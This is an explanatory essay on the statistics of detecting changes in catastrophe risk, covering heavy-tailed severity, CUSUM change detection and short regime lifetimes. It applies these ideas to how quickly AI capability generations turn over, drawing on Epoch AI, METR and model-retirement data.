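# Can an AI era end before its catastrophe risk can be measured?

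## How can a technological era end before its dangers are known?

Engineers, insurers and regulators judge the danger of a technology partly from its record of accidents. This works well for common accidents, because the record grows quickly. It is harder for catastrophes, because years may pass between them, and one or two cases are too few to tell whether the next is likely to be worse. It is harder still when a technology changes fast, as artificial intelligence (AI) does, because the accidents of five years ago may have involved machines and practices that no longer exist.

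Observers can measure how a technological era changes the likelihood of the worst outcomes only if the era's conditions last long enough for them to notice the change in the accident record. Otherwise the era ends before anyone has measured its effect, and a decrease in risk can go unnoticed as easily as an increase.

### The basic terms

A *regime* is a period in which the process that produces harmful events stays roughly the same, so an analyst can study its events together. A railway that runs the same trains on the same signals for thirty years is in one regime. Fitting every train with automatic brakes would begin a new regime, and earlier derailments would then be weaker evidence about later ones. The *regime lifetime*, L, is how long a regime lasts, thirty years in this case.

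A *large-harm event* is a single event that exceeds a stated threshold of harm, by default more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. One derailment that kills 60 people qualifies, but 60 accidents that kill one person each do not. The *event rate*, λ, is the expected number of large-harm events per year. A rate of 0.5 means one event every two years on average, but the gaps between events vary. If events occur independently at that rate, about one in seven four-year periods contains none.

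The *tail* of a severity distribution covers the rare, most harmful events, and in a *heavy tail* extreme events are far more common than a bell curve would allow. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates this with body height. If Americans' heights had the same average as now, about 1.7 metres, but followed a power law, which has a heavy tail, about 180 million people would be only 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past these people in a line would see long runs of short people and, rarely, a giant who shifts the average of everyone so far. Long periods without an extreme event are normal in such a distribution, so they are poor evidence that anything has improved.

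The *tail index*, a, expresses how heavy a tail is. Above a threshold x_min, the chance that an event exceeds size x is

P(X > x) = (x/x_min)^(-a)

and a smaller a means a heavier tail. Take a threshold of 50 deaths. With a = 1, one large event in ten exceeds 500 deaths and one in a hundred exceeds 5,000. With a = 0.5, about one in three exceeds 500 and one in ten exceeds 5,000. Real tails can be this heavy. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, Clauset's estimate corresponds to a tail index of 0.53. (Clauset prints 1.53, because that paper uses the density exponent, which is a + 1.)

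A *false alarm* occurs when a test signals a change that has not happened, and the *false-alarm interval* is the average number of events between alarms when nothing has changed. The *detection delay* is the time, or the number of events, between a real change and the alarm. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) gives an example with a stream of random readings that have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At reading 500 the average moves to 0.1. The shift is not visible in a plot of the readings, and a standard detection method takes about 500 further readings to find it. A sensor that takes one reading a second would collect those 500 readings in under nine minutes. If each reading were a catastrophe, and catastrophes came once every two years, the same delay would last about a thousand years.

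A crude rule for catastrophes shows how these quantities are related. Suppose an analyst declares that the tail has become heavier as soon as one event kills more than 5,000 people. While a stays at 1, one large event in 100 kills that many, so the false-alarm interval is 100 events. If a falls to 0.5, one in ten does, so the average detection delay is ten events, or twenty years at one large event every two years. Better tests combine evidence from several events, but they also can't detect a change until more events occur.

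### How often and how severe

Actuaries model how often large disasters occur separately from how severe they are. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies the standard insurance model to catastrophic losses from AI. One random process determines how many events have happened by a given date, a separate distribution determines the size of each loss, and the total is the sum of those losses. In the simplest version, frequency and severity are independent, so either can change without the other.

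In *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, Clauset and Gleditsch (2012) analysed the attacks of nearly 400 terrorist groups between 1968 and 2008. They found that as groups grew and gained experience, they attacked more often, but their individual attacks became no deadlier. Large groups killed more people in total because they attacked more often. An analyst who looked only at yearly deaths could easily have concluded that individual attacks had become deadlier.

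AI incidents may be becoming less frequent relative to use but more severe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI insurance firm's index in which incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use of AI grew by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent. Trout and colleagues consider the index data too noisy and too short for strong conclusions. The largest losses also seemed to grow. In 2022, an airline chatbot invented a refund policy. A 2025 lawsuit concerned false AI search results that allegedly cost a solar company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

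Even if the figures are right, the 80 percent fall is in incidents per unit of use. The event rate counts incidents per year, and that number rose. The growth of the largest loss has two possible explanations. Trout and colleagues attribute it to more consequential uses of AI, which would be a change in severity. But more incidents also produce a larger record, even when the tail has not changed. With a tail index of 1, four times as many events make the typical record about four times as large. To separate the two explanations, an analyst has to look at the whole distribution of loss sizes above the threshold.

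Severity is the main subject from here on. It is harder to measure than frequency because every large event helps us estimate frequency, but only the few most extreme events provide much information about the tail. Severity can also matter more. If the event rate doubles, a disaster of any given size becomes twice as frequent. If the tail index drops from 1 to 0.5, the share of large events that exceed 5,000 deaths grows tenfold, and the share that exceed 500,000 grows a hundredfold.

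### A benchmark from wars

Wars show how slowly a change in risk can be detected. In a 2018 study, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset used the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 to estimate how long the relative calm after 1945 must last before it counts as evidence of change. Large wars, which he defined as the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. Clauset simulated many histories in which the underlying process never changed, then extended the post-war pace into the future until 95 percent of the simulated histories contained more large wars than the extended record. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* quotes the paper's conclusion that the pattern must endure for "at least another 100–140 years". Clauset adds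 in a later chapter that the wait would be only a few decades shorter even if no large war had followed 2003.

Adding the 64 years already in the data gives a detection delay of roughly 165 to 205 years for a halving in the pace of large wars. That pace depends on both how often wars start and how big they become, so the figure doesn't measure the tail alone. It also comes from one test on one kind of record. In an interview for Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar "Long Peace" Is Fragile*, Clauset said that a model with more information, such as where wars were fought and by whom, might reduce the number somewhat. Still, the estimate draws on a long and fairly complete record of events that are hard to overlook. Few technologies have a comparable record or stay the same for two centuries.

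### How a regime ends undetected

The simplest reason is that too few events occur. If a regime lasts six years and has one large event every two years on average, an analyst can expect to see three. If the tail index has fallen from 1 to 0.5, the crude rule above has a 27 percent chance of raising an alarm with three events. The regime will therefore probably end without an alarm, even though each event has become ten times as likely to kill more than 5,000 people. An alarm is even less likely in a shorter regime, and AI is changing quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task coding agents can finish alone doubles about every four months.

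Late reports shrink the record further. Before an event can enter a severity distribution, somebody has to discover the harm, trace it to the technology and establish its size. Lawsuits often delay this. Trout and colleagues expect that some of the recent wrongful-death suits over AI systems could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each, and until they do, nobody knows which figure to record. Suppose it takes three years to establish the size of each event. At the end of a six-year regime, the analyst has usable figures only for the one or two events from the first half, instead of all three. The remaining figures arrive after the regime has ended and describe conditions that no longer exist.

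A regime can also end undetected if the process changes again before enough evidence builds up. Statisticians call such a temporary change a *finite-duration change*, or a transient one. The classical theory assumes that changes are permanent, so a good test is one with a short average delay before detection. But an average delay of ten events is of little use if the change lasts for only three. For changes that end, *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) recommends replacing the average delay with the probability of detection within a fixed interval, because in safety-critical systems an alarm after the required time-to-alert leaves safety seriously degraded.

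Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, turn that idea into a precise scoring rule. A test succeeds only if it raises an alarm within a set window of observations after a change begins, and a later alarm counts as a miss. Their illustration shows a stream with three temporary changes lasting 40, 35 and 60 observations. A change that brief, and as faint as the one in Veeravalli and Banerjee's example, which took about 500 observations to find, would usually end before any reliable test detected it. The necessary window length depends on the false-alarm interval and on how much evidence each event provides.

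Their mathematics also assumes that the analyst knows the distribution of outcomes before and after the change, that each change lasts at least as long as the allowed window, and that the process then returns to its old state. Analysts of a new technology do not have these advantages. AI capability does not return to its earlier level, so a third regime follows the second, with its own tail. An analyst who does not know where the boundary between them lies may pool events from both, and if the third regime is safer than the second, the average can hide how dangerous the second was.

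### "No change detected" and "nothing changed"

In all of these cases, the test found no change. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) explain in *Replication of null results* why such a null result does not show that the danger stayed the same. A test's *power* is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. A study with 80 percent power still misses a real effect of that size 20 percent of the time, and the lower the power, the weaker the evidence from a null result. In the example of the six-year regime, the power was 27 percent.

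Pawel and colleagues recommend measuring directly how strongly a null result supports "no effect" over "an effect". One such measure, the Bayes factor, divides the probability of the result if nothing changed by its probability if something did. The probability of three events without an alarm is 97 percent if the tail index stayed at 1 and 73 percent if it fell to 0.5, so the Bayes factor is 1.3. Someone who began with even odds of a change should still think it about 43 percent likely. By convention, a Bayes factor of 3 counts as substantial evidence. Reaching that with this rule would take twelve large events in a row without an alarm, or about 24 years.

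A change can begin long before it can be detected statistically. One study of hurricane damage in the United States estimated that a signal of climate change would take 260 years to emerge from the loss record. Ryan Crompton, one of its co-authors, told Scientific American for *Finding the Fingerprints of Climate Change in Storm Damage* that the average damage would shift throughout that period rather than jump suddenly at the end, but researchers could not confidently identify the shift until year 260. Coastal homeowners would bear the higher risk in the meantime, without statistical proof of it.

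A null result can limit how large the change may have been. Clauset uses the record of 95 wars this way. It cannot rule out a change in the process that produces wars, but it makes a dramatic one implausible. Three events without an alarm exclude far less. By the usual 5 percent standard, they are compatible with a rise from 1 percent to 60 percent in the share of large events that kill more than 5,000 people.

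## How many large events does it take to detect a changed tail?

If the tail index halves from 1 to 0.5, the standard formula gives a detection delay of about 15 large events. If it falls only to 0.7, the formula gives about 64. Both figures assume that the analyst knows the old tail and the size of every event exactly, so delays in practice are usually longer.

These delays are for a test that uses the size of every large event. The crude rule, which raises an alarm at the first event with more than 5,000 deaths, ignores much of the information in the record because it treats a disaster that kills 4,900 people the same as one that kills 51.

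### What one event reveals

Call the old tail index a0 and the new one a1. The mathematics becomes simple if the analyst takes the logarithm of each event's size. For a power law above the threshold x_min, also called a Pareto distribution,

P(ln(X/x_min) > y) = e^(-ay)

so the logarithm follows an exponential distribution with rate a and average 1/a. It averages 1 when a = 1 and 2 when a = 0.5. To find a heavier tail, the analyst only has to notice that the average logarithm has risen.

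The test gives each event a score, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier its size is under the new tail than under the old one. Dividing one exponential density by the other gives

score = ln(a1/a0) + (a0 − a1) × ln(X/x_min)

With a0 = 1, a1 = 0.5 and a threshold of 50 deaths, an event with 200 deaths scores zero because it is equally likely under both tails. Smaller events count against the new tail and larger ones count for it. An event with 50 deaths scores −0.69, one with 5,000 scores +1.61 and one with 500,000 scores +3.91. Scores are in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the odds in favour of the new tail by about 2.7.

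After the tail has changed, ln(X/x_min) averages 1/a1. Substituting that average into the score gives

information per event = ln(a1/a0) + a0/a1 − 1

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A fall from 1 to 0.5 yields 0.307 nats per event, and a fall to 0.7 yields 0.072. An event with the average score therefore raises the odds of the new tail by 36 percent if the index has halved, but by only 7 percent if it has fallen to 0.7.

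Improvements are harder to detect than deteriorations. A rise in the tail exponent from 1 to 1.43 is proportionally as large as a fall to 0.7 (1/0.7 = 1.43), but it yields only 0.057 nats of evidence per event on average. A heavier tail occasionally produces a giant event that would have been very unlikely before, whereas a lighter tail produces only an absence of giant events, so no single event can be strong evidence of it. The most evidence that one event can provide for a rise to 1.43 is 0.36 nats, and only when the event is right at the threshold.

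### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the scores. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives its standard form. The total starts at zero. After each event the analyst adds the new score, and resets the total to zero if it has fallen below zero. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level. Without the resets, a long run of small events under the old tail would build up a large negative total, which the evidence of a later change would first have to cancel.

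Here is an invented record, scored for a fall from 1 to 0.5, with an alarm level of 4.6:

| Deaths | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | −0.46 | 0 |
| 3,000 | +1.35 | 1.35 |
| 900 | +0.75 | 2.11 |
| 70 | −0.53 | 1.58 |
| 2,500 | +1.26 | 2.84 |
| 4,000 | +1.50 | 4.34 |
| 1,500 | +1.01 | 5.35, alarm |

None of these events killed more than 5,000 people, so the crude rule would have stayed silent throughout.

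A lower alarm level gives faster detection but more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with the same small shift that Veeravalli and Banerjee used, in which the average rises from 0 to 0.1 at reading 500. In one simulated run, a test with an alarm level of 2 detected the change 60 readings after it happened. With a level of 1, the test raised a false alarm at reading 112.

The usual choice of alarm level is the natural logarithm of the desired false-alarm interval. If nothing has changed, the scores added up from any given event have at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching ln(100), which is 4.6. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the work of the statistician Gary Lorden, explains how Lorden built on this kind of bound. The resulting false-alarm interval is at least 100 events. After a real change, the total rises on average by the information per event, so

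detection delay ≈ ln(false-alarm interval) / information per event

Lorden proved that no test can do better when the false-alarm interval is very long, and recent work such as *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) still starts from this result. For an old index of 1 and a false-alarm interval of 100 events, it gives:

| New tail index | Information per event (nats) | Delay in events | At 1 event a year | At 10 a year | At 100 a year |
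|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.307 | 15 | 15 years | 1.5 years | 8 weeks |
| 0.7 | 0.072 | 64 | 64 years | 6.4 years | 8 months |
| 1.43 | 0.057 | 81 | 81 years | 8.1 years | 10 months |

The average delay in the first row is longer than the ten events the crude rule needs to detect the same change with the same false-alarm interval of 100 events. This is because the formula is an approximation for very long false-alarm intervals, and 100 events is short. For Pareto severities, the averages can be calculated exactly. With an alarm level of 4.6, the test for a fall to 0.5 raises a false alarm only about once in 1,270 events, so the level is much higher than it needs to be. Lowering it to about 2.2 shortens the false-alarm interval to 100 events and the average delay to about 8. The same adjustment gives average delays of about 19 events for a fall to 0.7 and 25 for a rise to 1.43.

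No test with that false-alarm interval has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM, so the figures of 8, 19 and 25 are minimums. An analyst can reach them only if the old tail is known exactly and the alarm level is tuned to it. The larger figures from the formula leave some room for error, so they are better for planning.

### What lengthens the delay

An analyst has to estimate the old index a from past events, and with n events the standard error is about a/√n. With 25 events and an estimate of 1, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) gives a lower bound on the detection delay when the old distribution is uncertain. The test has to avoid false alarms under every old distribution that is still possible, so the information per event has to be measured against whichever of them is most similar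 to the new distribution. If the old index could be as low as 0.8, a fall to 0.5 yields 0.13 nats per event instead of 0.307, and the delay grows from 15 events to about 35. For a fall to 0.7, it grows from 64 events to nearly 500. If the old index could already have been 0.7, no number of new events is enough to detect a fall to 0.7.

Not knowing the new index matters much less. The analyst can score the record against every plausible new index and use whichever fits best. *Beyond boundaries* explains that the delay formula still holds to a first approximation, although the alarm level must be somewhat higher.

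Real severities often follow a power law only above some size, and the analyst has to decide where that tail begins. Fan, Glynn and Pelger (2018), in *Change-Point Testing and Estimation for Risk Measures in Time Series*, note that recommendations range from the top 5 to the top 20 percent of observations, and that estimates of the tail index are very sensitive to the choice. A high threshold leaves too few events, while a low one mixes in ordinary accidents that follow a different pattern. Suppose the power law starts at 500 deaths instead of 50. With a tail index of 1, only one in ten events above 50 deaths is that large, so if detection takes 15 usable events, it takes about 150 recorded ones.

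Fan and colleagues also point out that the tail index does not respond to changes of scale. If every accident became twice as deadly, the index would stay the same, and the change would appear as more events above the threshold. They propose monitoring the average loss among the worst cases instead, which does respond. However, their results for that average require the variance of severities to be finite, and a power law has finite variance only if its tail index is above 2. With an index of 1 or less, even the average is infinite.

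Ten accidents with a shared cause are weaker evidence of a changed tail than ten unrelated accidents, because whatever made one severe may have made the others severe too. *Change-point tests for the tail parameter of Long Memory Stochastic Volatility* (Betken, Giraudo and Kulik, 2020) simulates series in which turbulent periods persist. The test was set to raise false alarms in 5 percent of unchanged records, but under the strongest dependence simulated, it raised them in between 10 and 21 percent. An analyst can correct for this by requiring more evidence, but then has to wait for more events.

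If a report gives 600 deaths when the truth is 6,000, the event's score in the test for a fall to 0.5 drops by 1.15 nats, which cancels the contribution of nearly four average events. In the test for a fall to 0.7, the same mistake cancels the contribution of almost ten.

Errors in the records can also make a small change undetectable, however many events follow. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies changes in an average when a fraction ε of the observations may be wrong by any amount. For data with exponential tails, which include the logarithms of Pareto severities, no test can reliably find a shift smaller than roughly ε × ln(1/ε). If a tenth of the records are wrong, this limit is about 0.23. A fall in the tail index from 1 to 0.7 raises the average logarithm by 0.43, but a fall to 0.9 raises it by only 0.11.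 The paper leaves the exact constant open, so the 0.23 is only an order of magnitude. The length of the old record also limits the smallest detectable shift, to roughly one divided by the square root of the number of old observations.

Suppose again that it takes three years to establish the size of each event. At one large event a year, the detection delay grows from 15 years to 18. At 100 a year, it grows from eight weeks to more than three years.

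### What tail-index tests need in simulations

Published tests for a changed tail index are mostly retrospective, meaning they check whether the index stayed constant throughout a finished record. The analyst doesn't need to know the old index, the new index or the date of the change, so these tests give a more realistic idea of how many events are needed.

Betken and colleagues simulated records of 300, 500 and 1,000 observations and used the largest 10 or 20 percent as the tail. The table gives the share of records in which their test reported a change, for an original tail index of 1 and the weakest dependence they tried:

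| Observations in the record | Used as the tail | No change | Fall to 0.5 halfway | Fall to 0.5 after a quarter | Rise to 1.5 halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 | 10% | 64% | 18% | 11% |
| 300 | 60 | 8% | 82% | 27% | 13% |
| 500 | 50 | 9% | 84% | 25% | 13% |
| 500 | 100 | 7% | 95% | 53% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8% | 98% | 59% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 6% | more than 99% | 91% | 31% |

With 30 tail observations, the test usually detected a halving of the index if the change came halfway through the record. It was almost useless for detecting an improvement. When the index rose to 1.5, the test reported a change in 11 percent of records, compared with 10 percent of records in which nothing had changed. Even with 200 tail observations, it detected the improvement less than a third of the time.

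A fall in the index was much less likely to be detected when it came a quarter of the way through the record than when it came halfway. After the earlier change, there were three times as many observations from the new tail as from the old one, but too few from the old tail for comparison.

*Test for tail index change in stationary time series* (Kim and Lee, 2009) found the same pattern for a much larger change. In its simulations the index fell from 3 to 1, which yields 0.90 nats per event, about three times as much as a fall from 1 to 0.5. Using the 20 largest of 1,000 observations, the test detected the change 99 percent of the time if it came halfway through the record, but only 15 percent of the time if it came after a quarter. Using the 50 largest raised detection of the early change to 71 percent. This is a problem for new technologies because their histories are short, and the old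 regime may have produced only a handful of large events before the risk first changes.

The tests can detect a change quickly when data are plentiful. Betken and colleagues applied theirs to the daily returns of the S&P 500 share index in 2008 and found a change in the tail. They estimated that it occurred on 16 September, one day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. A stock market supplies about 250 returns a year, each recorded accurately the same day. If large events occurred once every two years, collecting 250 of them would take 500 years.

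### When the change ends

The delay formula assumes a lasting change. If the change may end before it is detected, the right aim depends on how useful a late alarm is. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky, 2023) contrasts pollution with an attack. Finding contaminated water is worthwhile even after the leak has stopped, so a short average delay may still be a reasonable aim. An alarm about an attack is worthless once the attack has succeeded, so the aim should be the highest possible chance of detection within a fixed window. A change in catastrophe risk resembles both cases. A late alarm cannot prevent the disasters of the period that has ended, but it can still correct a forecaster's view of how risk responds to new technology.

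The shortest possible detection window contains a single event. Heydari and Tajer (2018) prove in *Quickest Search for a Change Point* that the best method for this window is the Shewhart test, which uses only the latest observation. For a Pareto tail that may have become heavier, the test raises an alarm when an event exceeds a set size. If it averages one false alarm per 100 events, it has a 10 percent chance of detecting a fall in the tail exponent from 1 to 0.5 at the first event after the change, and a 4 percent chance of detecting a fall to 0.7. No other test can improve on those chances without more frequent false alarms.

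With a longer window, earlier events become useful too. Tajer and Heydari show that the best test on average combines the evidence for every possible starting point within the most recent window and discards anything older. Its alarm level also varies with the latest events, because promising evidence can make it worth waiting for one more event. When the window is much longer than ln(false-alarm interval) divided by the information per event, a fixed alarm level works almost as well.

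That same quantity also gives the shortest change that a test can reliably detect. Suppose a change could have begun at any of A events and lasts for n events. It produces about n × D nats of evidence, where D is the information per event. An unchanged stretch of the record produces that much misleading evidence with a probability of at most about e^(−nD), so among A possible starting points, chance alone produces about A × e^(−nD) such stretches. For the real change to stand out, this number has to be below one, which requires

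n > ln(A) / D

With A = 100, the shortest detectable change is again about 15 events for a fall to 0.5 and 64 for a fall to 0.7. This is a rough argument. A shorter change may still be detectable if it produces one or two enormous events, but an analyst can't rely on that.

Communications engineers study the same problem when a receiver has to find a short message in a long stretch of noise. *Sampling Constrained Asynchronous Communication* (Chandar and Tchamkerten, 2015) uses a model in which the period when the message might arrive grows exponentially with the amount of information in it, but the shortest delay for finding it grows only in proportion to that amount. The paper also shows that a receiver sampling below a certain rate almost always misses every symbol of the message, however it chooses when to look. An incomplete register of disasters can similarly miss every large event.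 If a regime has three large events on average and the register captures one in ten at random, there is a 74 percent chance that it contains none.

*Minimax and adaptive tests for detecting abrupt and possibly transitory changes* (2021) analyses temporary changes in the rate of events. A change has to be larger to be detected if the analyst knows neither when it began nor how long it lasted than if only one of the two is unknown. This increase in the required size grows slowly with the length of the record, so it matters less than a shortage of events.

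### Whether a regime lasts long enough

How likely is a regime to produce the events that a test needs? Suppose that large events arrive independently at rate λ, as in a Poisson process, and that the regime's lifetime is exponential with mean L. The regime then has the same chance of ending next month however old it is. At any moment, either the next large event or the end of the regime comes first. Events arrive at rate λ and the end arrives at rate 1/L, so the probability that an event comes first is

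λ / (λ + 1/L) = λL / (1 + λL)

After that event the situation is the same as before, because neither process depends on the past. For the regime to produce at least n events, an event has to come first n times in a row:

P(at least n events) = (λL / (1 + λL))^n

The result depends only on n and on λL, the average number of large events per regime. The table covers the delays from the formula and the shorter ones for a perfectly tuned test:

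| Events needed | What they would detect | λL = 2 | λL = 10 | λL = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Fall to 0.5, tuned test | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 15 | Fall to 0.5, formula | 0.002 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| 19 | Fall to 0.7, tuned test | less than 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| 64 | Fall to 0.7, formula | almost 0 | 0.002 | 0.53 |

A regime that lasts four years on average, with one large event every two years, has λL = 2 and a 1 in 440 chance of producing at least 15 large events. λL has to be about 21 for an even chance of reaching 15 events, and about 92 for an even chance of reaching 64. At one large event a year, regimes would have to last about 21 years on average to meet the first condition and about 92 years to meet the second.

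These probabilities depend on the assumption that regime lifetimes are exponential, which allows for many short regimes and a few very long ones. If every regime lasted exactly L years, the chance of 15 events at λL = 10 would fall from 0.24 to 0.08, because no regime would last unusually long. At λL = 100, the chance of 64 events would rise from 0.53 to nearly 1.

The table also does not give the probability of an alarm before the regime ends, because a test can raise one before its average delay has passed. Under the crude rule, if the index has fallen to 0.5, one large event in ten sets off an alarm, so alarms arrive at a rate of λ/10. The chance that one comes before the regime ends is 17 percent at λL = 2, 50 percent at λL = 10 and 91 percent at λL = 100. If nothing has changed, the chances of a false alarm in the same period are 2, 9 and 50 percent. A false-alarm interval of 100 events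 is therefore clearly too short at λL = 100, while at λL = 2 false alarms are rare but the rule misses five changes out of six.

*Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* derives the best test for short regimes when each further observation has a fixed chance of belonging to the same regime, as it does here. The test is a CUSUM in which the analyst subtracts ln(1 + 1/(λL)) nats from the score after every event, to allow for the possibility that the change has already ended. At λL = 10, this discount is 0.095 nats, which leaves most of the 0.307 nats that an average event provides after a fall to 0.5. At λL = 2, it is 0.405 nats, so an average event lowers the score, and an alarm requires a few extreme events close together. An average event raises the score only if a regime has more than about 3 large events for a fall to 0.5, or more than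 about 13 for a fall to 0.7.

Simulations in the same paper show that short changes are harder to detect, even with better data. The readings were normally distributed, and each change raised their mean by 1.2 standard deviations, which provides 0.72 nats of information per reading. The optimal test caught 15 percent of changes when they lasted five readings on average, 35 percent when they averaged ten and 56 percent when they averaged twenty. These rates are low partly because the test was allowed only a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm in any 20 readings.

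A changed tail can still be detected after a regime has ended. Late reports add to the record, and a retrospective analyst may know from other sources when the regime began and ended, and so need not search every possible period. Suppose the analyst also knows that the old tail index was 1 and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false positive. With three events, the best test then has a 39 percent chance of detecting a fall to 0.5 and an 18 percent chance of detecting a fall to 0.7. With 15 events, the chances are 86 and 43 percent. But a regime produces no more events once it is over, so if it produced only three, waiting longer can't raise the chance of detecting a fall to 0.5 above 39 percent.

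The next regime may also differ from the original one. *Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics* (Zou, Fellouris and Veeravalli, 2017) studies systems that pass through several temporary phases after a change, such as a power grid after a line fails. Its tests accumulate evidence across phases, so a change that begins in a short phase can still set off an alarm in a later one. The alarm means only that the original conditions no longer hold, so the analyst may still not know how dangerous the short phase was.

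## How long does a generation of AI capability last?

A generation of AI capability lasts from about seven weeks to several years, depending on what counts as a generation. A model may lose first place in the rankings within weeks, stay on sale for another year and remain in use long after that. Any of these periods could serve as the regime lifetime L. The choice matters because, at a given event rate, a regime that lasts ten times as long produces ten times as many large harms for an analyst to study.

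Researchers have measured *capability turnover*, the replacement of one generation by the next, using test scores, sales and use. These don't measure harm, so they don't show whether harm changes at the same pace.

### Time at the top

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each model that beat every earlier one on release, Epoch counted the days until the next such model came out. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest of those leads, at 98 days.

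The seven-week figure makes turnover look faster than it is, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year at the top with a score of 126.5 against 126.2, although the margin of error on each score is several points. Under a stricter rule, a new generation would start only when a model's 90 percent interval lies entirely above the interval of the model that began the previous generation. By that rule, in Epoch's data of 1 September 2026, GPT-4's generation lasts 18 months, until OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024. The next five generations last between 96 and 120 days each. The fifth ended in March 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro began a generation that had not ended 180 days later.

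By this rule, a generation that the index can reliably tell apart from the last one takes three to four months, and sometimes longer.

### Length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times human experts on tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then finds the agent's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an uncertainty interval of 107 to 161 days. Its estimate for the period since 2024 alone was 89 days.

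Part of the apparent speed came from a change in the tasks. METR's older set gave 165 days for the same period since 2023. The new set has 228 tasks instead of 170. METR used it to retest only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

Later work supports the trend more than the individual scores. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error in those times could still raise or lower each model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated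 METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. The models also designed evaluations, but METR staff considered none of them useful.

Data are scarcest for the newest models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running list with its last logged update in May 2026, has no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A more powerful version of GPT-5.5 had taken first place on Epoch's index that April. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model and does not test every model. It also warns that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks used for the list.

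A doubling time gives the length of a generation only once we define how much longer the tasks must become before a new one begins. If they must become ten times longer, a generation lasts about 14 months, or 12 to 18 months across METR's interval. But the same multiple can reflect a large or small change in ability, depending on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for a model.

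### Time in use

People keep using a model after it loses first place. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) measures how long scientists keep using a language model in their research. The study covers 62 models and more than 108,000 papers that cite them. A classifier separated background references from actual use and found that about 22,500 papers had used a model. Trišović then fitted a curve to each model's yearly use and defined the model's lifespan as the time its use stayed above half its peak.

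Each later year of release is associated with a 23 percent shorter lifespan. Compounded over four years, this means a model from 2023 would last about a third as long as one from 2019. Use also peaked sooner, four years after release for the 2019 models and a year and a half after release for the 2023 models. The year of release predicted lifespan better than a model's size, design or openness.

The study may be biased towards short lifespans. It estimates lifespans only for models whose use has already peaked, which leaves out recent models that are still gaining users. This affects few cases, because 57 of the 62 models qualified, and the result weakened only modestly when Trišović required a longer record for every model. A more important limit is that each model needed three years of recorded use by the end of 2025, which excludes everything released after 2023. The figures also describe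 scientists, who may switch models sooner or later than hospitals, banks or criminals.

A model's retirement date is the date its developer stops offering it. According to Anthropic's deprecation page, Claude 3 Opus lasted about 22 months, from February 2024 to January 2026, and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasted 16 and 12 months. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after release, according to its own deprecation page. These dates are exact, but they record business decisions. A developer may retire a model because it is expensive to run, even if its successor is no more dangerous.

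Retirement applies only to closed models, which run on the developer's computers. Trišović points out that anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it indefinitely. The generation of such a model therefore has no definite end.

### Broader shifts

A regime might also change only when AI starts to work in a new way. The clearest example is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first two in September 2024. Since then, the highest score on the Epoch index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. Epoch AI's two trend lines are almost five points apart at the changeover, or about nine months of progress at the old pace.

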